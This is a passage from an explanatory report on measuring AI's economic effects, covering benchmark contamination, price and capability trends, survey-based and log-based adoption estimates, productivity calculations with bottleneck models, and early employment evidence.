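A developer can raise a model's score by training it on problems that resemble a public benchmark, and sometimes the benchmark's questions end up in the training data. If followers do this more than leaders, they look closer to the leaders than they are. When scores rise by 14 ECI points a year, inflating a follower's score by three points more than the leader's would shorten the measured delay by about two and a half months.

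CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On the public SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the model scored 75.3%, not far behind GPT-5.5's 81.0%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

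The two tests involve different work, however, so training to the test may not explain the whole difference. Opus 4.8's odds of passing were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both benchmarks, whereas a large unfair advantage for GLM-5.2 on the public one would probably have made the ratio smaller there. Stronger evidence that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open-weight models comes from Epoch AI, which also thinks these models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks and therefore expects its own estimate of the delay to be too short.

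Contaminated tests distort price indices too. When Zhu removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, about two-thirds of the original 0.73. The trend can change even when the ranking doesn't, because a quality-adjusted price depends on how far apart the models are in quality, not just on their order.

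### Rising bills and restricted access

The best available performance can get more expensive even as any given ability gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the total cost rises tenfold. Epoch AI explains that harder tasks often take more steps, which the user pays for every time, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers.

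Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Du (2026) found that token prices for the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, while those for flagship models showed almost no steady trend. Some of the improvement in benchmark scores also comes from spending more to run the models. Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant.

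Many users can wait for a new capability to become cheap, though they may not use it even then. Others can't wait, particularly if they have opponents. If attackers use the newest model against a bank's network, the bank may need that model to defend itself, whatever it costs.

Developers sometimes withhold their most capable models from sale for safety or commercial reasons. Even when they release one, the public may get less capability than the test scores suggest, because CAISI tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off, and the versions on general sale have those safeguards on.

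Restrictions on a closed model become much less effective once a comparable open-weight model appears, because users can remove the open model's safeguards and its developer can't recall the copies. AISI therefore treats the period before that release as time for defenders to prepare. The price may also drop sharply then. On cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

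## Measuring who uses AI and for what

A capability can cost a fraction of a cent and still go unused, so adoption has to be measured separately from price. Surveys, payment records and AI companies' logs all measure it, but their results differ widely. Estimates of how much of American business or the American workforce uses AI range from about 25% to 78%, largely because researchers count different things.

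### The adoption curve

Economists usually expect the use of a new technology to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer potential users remain. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn across American states. One way to write the formula is

*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + 9e^(−*b*(*t* − *s*))).

*A*(*t*) is the share that has adopted by date *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *b* is the speed and *s* is the start, which Griliches set at the date when adoption reaches a tenth of its ceiling. Adoption takes 4.4/*b* years to rise from a tenth to nine-tenths of the ceiling. Separating the start, speed and ceiling let Griliches explain each one. The start depended on seed companies, which bred hybrids first for the regions where they expected to sell most. The speed and ceiling were higher where farmers gained more from switching.

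The ceiling is very hard to estimate early on. While adoption is far below it, the formula is close to (*K*/9)e^(*b*(*t* − *s*)), so a higher ceiling with a later start gives nearly the same curve.

The US Census Bureau's business survey shows how little a year of data settles. According to the readings in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share of US employer businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Fitting the curve to those 24 readings with three different ceilings gives these results:

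| Assumed ceiling | Start | Speed per year | Fitted rise, Nov 2025 to Oct 2026 | Forecast for Nov 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | August 2023 | 0.81 | 16.6% to 23.7% | 39% |
| 60% | October 2023 | 0.60 | 16.8% to 23.8% | 53% |
| 100% | September 2024 | 0.50 | 16.8% to 23.9% | 71% |

All three curves miss the readings by about 0.4 percentage points on average, so the data give almost no reason to prefer one, but their forecasts for 2030 are 32 points apart. A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as how many firms have work that AI could usefully do. The ceiling may also rise as models improve or get cheaper, because more firms will have a reason to use them.

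### How many people use AI, and how much

Total AI use is the number of users multiplied by average use per user. A survey that counts only users can miss most of a change in total use.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, up from 31% in November 2024. Average weekly hours of use among these users stayed flat over the same period. Hours of AI use per worker, counting non-users, therefore rose by roughly 45%, and nearly all of the increase came from new users. Experienced users may still have increased their hours. If newcomers use AI less than they do, the average would otherwise have fallen.

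Many people who use AI don't use it much. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports from the same survey that 41% of workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

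Use also spans most occupations, but usually only some of the workers in each. Bick and colleagues found that more than 20% of workers used generative AI in four out of five detailed occupations, but use exceeded 70% in only about one in six occupations and in no individual task. So people who do very similar work often make different choices about AI.

Whether someone uses AI for a task seems to depend more on the worker than on the task. In a regression, the task accounted for about 11% of the variation in AI use. Adding the worker's identity raised this to 44%, while adding age, sex, race and education instead raised it only to about 13%. One explanation is that people make the effort once to learn what AI is good for and can then apply the lesson to other tasks. Workers who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation,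 out of an average of 4.7 tasks per worker.

Early adopters may just be keener on AI, so Bick and colleagues also looked at people whose other tasks were ones many workers use AI for. A ten-point rise in AI use on someone's other tasks went with a rise of about five to seven points on the task in question. This is better evidence of learning, though it still depends on enthusiasts not ending up with tasks that suit AI within their broad occupation. If learning is the cause, use should keep deepening for years after people first try AI, even if the models stay the same.

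Hours of use are becoming a worse measure of how intensively people use AI as it works for longer on its own. In data that Anthropic collected in spring 2026, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in its chat and office products, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, contained a single human prompt. Measured in hours, the Claude Code user would appear to be a much lighter user. Spending on tokens would also reflect the work the AI does, but most adoption surveys don't measure it.

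### Why the surveys disagree

The wording of a survey question can nearly double the measured adoption rate. When the Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in September 2023, it asked whether they had used it in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026), 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% did by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18%. With the change, reported use rose by 159% among manufacturers but only 47% among professional services firms, probably because a manufacturer can use AI for emails and accounts without using it to make anything.

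The bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, to comply with an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new question, whose examples include customer service agents and software for setting prices. A business that uses only an ordinary chatbot can therefore report using "Super Intelligence". So far the change has made little visible difference to the national rate, which was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

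Other organisations count different things:

- Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks enterprises with at least ten employees whether they use any of a list of AI technologies, such as speech recognition or machine learning.
- The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asks business executives about AI in its Survey of Business Uncertainty, then weights each firm by its number of employees.
- Ramp, a company that handles business spending, looks for payments to AI companies among its customers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports the results.
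- Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given quarter. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains that it starts from anonymised records of activity on devices and adjusts for internet access and for the devices it can't see. The Chinese technology site ITHome gives the latest figures in IT之家's *微软报告* (2026).

| Source | What counts as use | Unit | Latest figure |
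|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks | US employer businesses | 25.0% (to November 1, 2026) |
| Bick and colleagues | Yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | US workers aged 18–64 | 45% (May 2026) |
| Atlanta Fed | Executive says the firm uses AI | US firms, weighted by employees | 78% (November 2025) |
| Ramp | Firm pays an AI company | Ramp's business customers | Over half (September 2026) |
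| Eurostat | At least one listed AI technology | EU enterprises with 10 or more employees | 20% (2025) |
| Microsoft | Used a generative AI product in the quarter | People aged 15–64 | US 33.0%, world 18.8% (second quarter of 2026) |

The choice of unit alone can produce most of this range. For example, suppose ten firms have 1,000 workers between them, with 910 at one firm and ten at each of the others. If 300 workers at the large firm and all ten at one small firm use AI, and the other firms don't use it, then 20% of firms use AI, 31% of workers use it, and 92% of workers have an employer that uses it. US employment is also concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. They are also the heaviest users of AI, at about 41% in Willison's average of six surveys up to October 2026.

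Allen thinks differences in unit and sampling are probably the biggest reason the surveys disagree, but Census figures suggest they can't explain everything. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. The Atlanta Fed's weighted figure from about the same time was 78%, so weighting the Census figure closes only 14 points of a 60-point gap.

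Differences in who answers the surveys probably explain much of the remaining gap. Executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI, as Allen notes, while about one in ten Census respondents said they didn't know. Some Census respondents may also still have the older, narrower question in mind. These differences don't show which number is more accurate, and the two surveys may also use different thresholds for how much AI a firm must use to count as a user.

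Microsoft's figure for the United States is also hard to reconcile with the worker survey. Microsoft estimated that 33% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. In May, 62% of the respondents to Bick and colleagues' survey said they used it at work or elsewhere. The survey question set no time limit, and Microsoft counts only selected websites and apps. These differences are more likely to explain the gap than the survey's exclusion of 15- to 17-year-olds, which is too small a difference to matter much. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that Microsoft's method leaves out AI features inside other software, and that some countries without enough data get a regional average.

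Ramp's figure has a similar limitation, because its customers aren't a random sample of businesses and its records miss employees who use free tools. Government household surveys can also be easy to misread. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) opens with the finding that 57% of Americans have used AI, but the Census question behind it covered anyone in the respondent's household. The bureau collected those answers in June 2025 and published them ten months later, in April 2026.

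A flawed question asked consistently is more useful for tracking the trend than a better question that keeps changing. The Census series also has some value as a leading indicator, because businesses report whether they expect to use AI within six months. In 2023 they expected use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. By late 2025 their forecasts were much more accurate, according to TechInformed's account of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

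### From conversations to occupations

Surveys can count AI users but are bad at showing what people use AI for, because they can't ask each worker about thousands of tasks. The Anthropic Economic Index instead analyzes conversations with Claude. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from one week in February, drawn from both Claude.ai, its consumer service, and the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

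An automated system assigns each conversation to the closest task in the O\*NET catalogue. For example, it might match a request to debug a program with a task listed under software developers. Anthropic's researchers can then count conversations by task and occupation without reading the transcripts, and attach the average US wage for each kind of work.

Anthropic also has Claude estimate several basic features of each conversation, which it calls "economic primitives". These include whether the conversation is for work, coursework or personal use, how long the task would take a person without AI, how many years of education the prompt reflects, how much autonomy the user gives Claude, and whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic separately classes the style of use as automation if the user hands over the task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user works through it with Claude.

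The task counts give what Anthropic calls observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. Theoretical exposure is the share that a language model could do or greatly speed up. If a model could help with 12 of an occupation's 20 tasks, and five of the 20 appear in Claude's records, the occupation's theoretical exposure is 60% and its observed exposure is 25%. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues developed a widely used measure of theoretical exposure, which counts a task as exposed if a GPT-4-level model could at least double a worker's productivity on it.

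Theoretical exposure scores only roughly predict who uses AI. Bick and colleagues compared several of these scores with their survey and found that they accounted for between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores suggested, with just 7.6% of receptionists using it. Confidential data and rigid procedures may hold them back. Chief executives, who have more freedom to decide how to work, used it more than expected, at nearly 80%.

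Observed exposure avoids guesswork, but it doesn't measure how many people in an occupation use AI. A few bookkeepers who use Claude often could put several bookkeeping tasks on the list even if most bookkeepers have never used it.

### What Claude's records show

The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. Some of that drop may reflect AI spreading to new kinds of work, but programmers were also moving from Claude.ai to the API, where the ten most common tasks had risen from 28% of use in August to 33%. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because some students were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The average wage attached to the tasks fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, mostly because people did less coding on Claude.ai and more often asked simple questions about things like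 sport and the weather.

Another measure of breadth is the share of jobs in which people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. It had reached about 49% by November and barely changed with the February data. The measure is cumulative, so it cannot fall, even if people stop using Claude for a task they once tried.

AI use is becoming more even across US states but less even across countries. The five states with the highest use per person accounted for 30% of the US total in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026, after adjusting for population. If use per person were equal in every state, their share would be about 10%. The convergence is slowing, though, and Anthropic now estimates that states will reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five. Across countries, the share of population-adjusted use in the 20 countries with the heaviest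 use rose from 45% to 48% between November and February.

Microsoft also finds a widening international gap, but its figures are as consistent with a delay as with a permanent divide. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, use rose from 27.5% to 28.8% in the Global North and from 15.4% to 16.2% in the Global South. The gap grew by half a percentage point, but use grew slightly faster proportionally in the South (5.2% compared with 4.7%). Two regions on the same S-shaped curve would show this pattern if one started later. The gap in percentage points would keep growing until the region that started earlier approached its ceiling.

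Anthropic's country figures are more worrying because they imply that use grew faster in the countries that already used Claude most. Equal proportional growth would have left each country's share unchanged. Anthropic counts conversations rather than people, so the reason could be that existing users in rich countries are using Claude more.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a survey, and it linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to records of what they did with Claude between mid-May and early June. Respondents said AI could do more of their work than observed exposure for their occupations indicated, but less than theoretical exposure did. Anthropic suggests that observed exposure is lower because nobody does every task that O\*NET lists for their occupation, and because the survey reached people who use AI more than most. Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a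 larger share of their tasks within a year, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of them.

These answers are weak evidence about the wider workforce, because about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The comparisons within the sample are more useful. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. Anthropic thinks experience brings knowledge of a particular workplace that is hard for AI to imitate. Experienced people may also notice more of AI's mistakes.

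### One company's records

Claude is popular with programmers, so its usage records overstate how much most people use AI for programming. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, and that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025) analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and found that people most often wanted help with gathering information and writing.

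Differences in customers can't explain all of the disagreement. Bick and colleagues compared the task shares from Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and their own survey, and no pair had a correlation above 0.4. They think much of the disagreement comes from how software sorts chats into tasks. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper both appear to be editing, and the software usually has no information about their occupations. It put over 15% of ChatGPT chats under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation for which O\*NET lists that task. Occupational exposure scores built from chat logs contain the same error.

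Even perfect sorting would not turn chats into adoption rates. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about task *t* as

*Cₜ* = *ωₜ* × *aₜ* × *nₜ*,

where *ωₜ* is the task's share of all work, *aₜ* is the share of people doing it who use AI, and *nₜ* is the number of chats each use takes. Suppose that writing reports is 10% of work, that 20% of the people who do it use AI, and that each use takes one chat. Fixing programs is 2% of work, 50% use AI for it, and each use takes eight chats. Programming would then produce four times as many chats as report writing, although only half as many people use AI for it.

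A company's logs also leave out everyone who doesn't use its product, and most of what its own users do elsewhere. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's records for ChatGPT Enterprise exclude personal accounts, rival systems and software that customers build on OpenAI's models. When work moves between products, as coding did at Anthropic, the change in the logs can look like a change in the economy. Companies choose what to publish and have an interest in showing that people find their products useful. Still, logs record what people did rather than what they remember doing, and Anthropic now samples its logs daily, whereas household survey results can take months to appear. Logs are best for spotting new uses early, though surveys are better for measuring how common those uses are.

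### Does diffusion take decades?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone and expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a product's arrival from its adoption by individuals and from diffusion, the slower process in which organisations and institutions change around it. They compare AI to electricity, which brought large gains only after factory owners rebuilt their factories and reorganised the work.

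Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) describe chatbots as having had the fastest take-up among workers of any new technology. They cite Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose survey question copied the wording the Census Bureau used to ask about computers between 1984 and 2003, which makes the comparison with computers unusually fair. But Bick, Blandin and Deming's 2024 paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that while overall adoption had been faster than that of the personal computer or the internet, adoption at work had been about as fast as that of the personal computer.

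About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most did so rarely, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Adoption at work has grown a lot since then, but hours per user have not. If the 45% of workers who used AI in May 2026 each spent 1.5 hours a week on it, as the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey did, AI use would take up about 1.7% of a 40-hour week across the workforce. Among firms whose workers used generative AI for their tasks, nearly 65% limited it to three or fewer types of task.

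The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to about what has happened so far. People who stress speed count anyone who uses AI at all. By that standard "decades" already looks too long, since in the curves fitted to the Census data, adoption takes five to nine years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor count changes in how organisations work, and data on first use can't show how long those changes will take. ChatGPT is four years old, so nobody can yet confirm a claim about decades, but a sustained rise in the number of tasks per user, or evidence that firms are redesigning jobs around AI, would count against it. The Census Bureau now asks about changes to workflows, which should help test the claim.

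Software may be the first exception. Microsoft reports that developers published code changes 78% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which it links to better AI coding tools. Microsoft sells such tools, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more useful software. Even so, the increase is in how much people produce rather than how many have tried a chatbot, and it happened within a year.

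Griliches fitted separate curves because farmers in Iowa and Alabama had different reasons to plant hybrid corn, and businesses in different industries likewise have different reasons to use AI. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), about 40% of businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI in spring 2026, compared with about 14% in retail. A forecast that adoption will take decades could therefore be right for retailers but badly wrong for software companies.

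## Measuring the effects on output, prices and jobs

Economists look at productivity to see what the economy gains from AI. Adoption figures can't show this, because an hour spent with AI may save a day's work or nothing. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity compares output with all the labour and capital used to produce it, so it rises when an economy gets more from the same workers and machines.

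### Adding up the time saved

One way to estimate AI's contribution is to measure the time it saves on each task and add up the savings. The usual rule, Hulten's theorem, weights each saving by the cost of the work it affects:

gain in labour productivity = the sum over all tasks of *w* × ln(time without AI / time with AI),

where *w* is the task's share of all wages. A task that takes up 10% of the time in an occupation that earns 5% of all wages has a *w* of 0.5%. Multiplying the total by labour's share of national income, roughly 0.6, gives the gain in total factor productivity, because wages are only part of the cost of production.

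Suppose people use AI for tasks that account for 20% of wages, and it cuts the time for each from 60 minutes to 24. The logarithm of 60/24 is 0.92, so the gain in log labour productivity is 0.20 × 0.92, or about 0.18. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and 1.1 points to total factor productivity growth.

Anthropic reached the same totals in late 2025 by adding up estimated time savings across many tasks. It had Claude estimate, from 100,000 conversations, how long each task would have taken a professional without AI (1.4 hours on average) and how long it took with AI (about 80% less). Anthropic counted no gain for tasks missing from its records. It also assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI over ten years and that the models would not improve.

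Claude's time estimates are weak evidence of how much time AI saves. On 1,000 software tasks with tracked times, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, slightly below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But this comparison tests only estimates of how long work takes without AI. Claude can't observe the time people spend checking and fixing its work after the chat ends. Controlled trials have mostly found smaller savings than Claude estimates, ranging from 56% to less than zero.

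In January 2026 Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million conversations and again got 1.8 points a year. It included only tasks with at least 200 conversations, a cut-off it chose to reproduce the earlier result, so the match does little to confirm that result. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would have given about 5 points a year.

Anthropic then adjusted for failed tasks by multiplying the saving on each task by Claude's success rate. This lowered the estimate to 1.2 points a year for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. Claude also judged whether it had succeeded (Anthropic, 2026).

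Even this adjustment may overstate the gain, because it assumes that a failure saves no time, when it may waste some. In the example above, a success rate of two-thirds lowers the gain from 1.8 points to 1.2 under Anthropic's method. But if each failure wastes 24 minutes and the worker then has to do the whole task by hand, the average time is 24 + 60/3 = 44 minutes, and the gain is only 0.6 points. Anthropic defends its method on the grounds that workers may use AI only for the parts of a task where it works.

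Other economists have applied the same theorem and reached very different totals. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Anthropic's figures with Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of about 0.06 points a year, which is roughly 16 times lower. Both calculations start from tasks that make up 18–20% of wages. Adhikari attributes the gap to the assumed speed-up, which is 1.2 to 1.6 times in laboratory experiments and 9 to 12 times in Claude's usage data. But the formula uses logarithms, so the midpoints of those ranges would put the two estimates only about seven times apart. Anthropic also assumed that everyone would use AI for these tasks, while Acemoglu expected firms to find only about a quarter of the exposed tasks worth automating within ten years.

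### Bottlenecks and weak links

The calculation so far assumes that more of one kind of work can easily make up for less of another. Often it can't. If a home inspector's reports take no time to write, the inspector still has to drive to each house. When a share *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

The denominator is the time the job now takes, as a share of the original time. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*). The table shows what happens when AI speeds up half the work.

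| Speed-up of the affected half | Output with bottlenecks | Output under the earlier formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.41 times |
| 10 times | 1.82 times | 3.16 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times |
| Free and instant | 2 times | Unlimited |

The two formulas give nearly the same result for small improvements but very different results for large ones. Cutting the time for half the work to zero only doubles output, because the other half takes as long as before.

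Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily tasks can replace each other. The earlier formula has a *σ* of 1, and a lower *σ* means that weak links limit output more. When Anthropic set *σ* at 0.5 within each occupation, its estimate fell from 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9. Counting failures as well lowered the estimates only a little further, to 0.8 for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API, because work that AI doesn't speed up was already holding back most of the gain.

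Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole economy. If tasks that account for a share *x* of GDP become free, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *x*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

At *σ* = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − *x*), so output again doubles when half the economy becomes free. Software is about 2% of GDP, so making it free would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3 and put cognitive labour at a third of GDP. At that *σ*, making cognitive labour free would raise output by less than 20%, and making 95% of the economy free would multiply it by only 3.6.

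These small numbers depend partly on what happens to the displaced workers. The bottleneck formula for a single job assumes that people spend the time they save on the rest of the job. Jones and Tonetti's formula keeps the amount of other work fixed, as if the displaced workers stayed idle. If they could all move into that other work and add as much value there as the existing resources do, the gain from free cognitive labour would be nearly 80%. That figure is optimistic because office workers can't all quickly become electricians, but some would move.

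Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with automation speeding up research as well as production. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their previous trend. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and income heads towards infinity before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The historical data behind both simulations are shaky. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated in each period, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

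As Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, weak links explain much of the disagreement between economists and people in the AI industry. According to Conversable Economist (2026), Jones accepts that AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era" but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. The main question is whether there is essential work that AI will never be able to do. If there is, growth eventually slows to the pace at which people improve at that work. If AI can eventually do all essential work, the last few tasks it learns matter most, and output could look unremarkable until shortly before it learns them.

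Output is a poor indicator of danger from AI. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links can delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward the risks, because breaking one link can damage a whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software might barely raise GDP but still help someone hack the financial system.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

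Economists can also look for AI's effects in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) asked what those statistics would show if information technology were about to push growth above 20% a year. The answer again depends on how easily computers can replace labour and other inputs. If they can do so readily, spending should shift towards computers and growth should accelerate. Otherwise, further improvements in computing will eventually have little effect on the economy.

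Nordhaus proposed six tests of production. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of them and drops the rest.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises towards 100% | Yes, but over a century away | One strong reading, two mild |
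| Capital grows ever faster than output | No | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
| Capital readily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Hidden productivity gains appear outside information technology | No | Dropped as too hard to measure |

Stanford's full list has 12 indicators, of which two show strong evidence, four mild and six neutral. For each series, the researchers fit a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, hold the trend flat at its 2010 level, and simulate how far the series would normally stray from that level. A reading above 95% of the simulations counts as strong. A series can therefore be rated strong just by continuing to rise as it did before ChatGPT, and the researchers describe both strong readings as continuations of a historical trend.

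Nordhaus also tested whether people buy so much more of a product when its relative price falls that it takes up a larger share of their spending. If they do, fast-improving industries come to make up more of the economy. Across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, he found that spending tended to shift away from products whose relative prices fell. AI could be an exception. If its price halves and people buy three times as much, spending on it rises by half. But even if spending shifts toward AI, it may not shift toward other products that get cheaper. Nordhaus showed that consumer demand alone can speed up growth without causing a singularity.

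Productivity has looked stronger since Stanford's July update. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. It has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

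A single quarter is weak evidence, though. A month earlier, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the bureau's first estimate for the same quarter. The bureau then revised it by 1.3 points, more than the yearly boost Anthropic projected after counting failures. Productivity growth over the past year was 2.4%, barely above the 2.2% average since 1947 and well below the 4.2% at which Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation begins.

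Economists also disagree about whether AI is the cause of faster productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the decade's average, and argued that firms were starting to benefit from their investments in AI (Fortune, 2026). The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* was more sceptical, because workers were using generative AI in only 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025. Even if productivity growth has accelerated, it could have other causes, such as better management or a shift towards more productive industries.

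### Jobs

A large effect on a small group might not show up in national employment figures. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for such an effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using monthly records up to July 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared age groups in occupations with different exposure to AI, controlling for events that affected a whole firm. Since generative AI became widespread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to young workers in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. Pay changed little.

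The pattern fits the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience. But the design can't rule out other shocks to junior staff in those occupations after 2022, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology. The main result held when technology firms were removed from the data, which makes that explanation less likely. The 13% fall is relative to young people's employment in less exposed jobs, so if that employment had grown by 5%, the actual fall would be about 9%.

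Other studies have found little change. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official employment records. In the 2025 version of their study, they compared changes in the earnings and hours of chatbot users and other workers, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved only about 3% of their working time. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had during the early spread of the internet, and found no discernible disruption 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

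These findings can all be true. If young people in highly exposed occupations made up 2% of the workforce, losing 13% of their jobs would lower total employment by about a quarter of a percent, which is easy to miss. Comparisons of people who already have jobs also leave out people whom firms never hired. The Danish data end in 2024 and the payroll data in mid-2025, so neither covers the effects of the much more capable agents that followed.

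More recently, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of 2025 job gains from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with gains of 1.46 million in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, US output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked didn't change. AI could produce that combination by replacing workers, but so could a labour force that had stopped growing for other reasons. Comparing unemployment among workers exposed to AI with unemployment among similar but less exposed workers would be a better guide than the national total.

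The share of a job that AI can do doesn't determine whether the job will disappear. Anthropic calculated how much of each occupation's working time Claude could successfully cover. Data entry workers scored high although records of Claude's use covered only two of their nine tasks, because one of those takes up most of their day. The effect on a job also depends on which tasks remain. Claude covers much of a travel agent's planning but leaves ticketing and payments, so the job may need less skill. For property managers, it covers routine record-keeping and leaves negotiation. Citing a theory by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, Anthropic suggests that wages might fall and employment rise for travel agents, with the reverse for property managers. Employment figures alone would then show an improvement for travel agents even if their wages fell.

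### What GDP can miss

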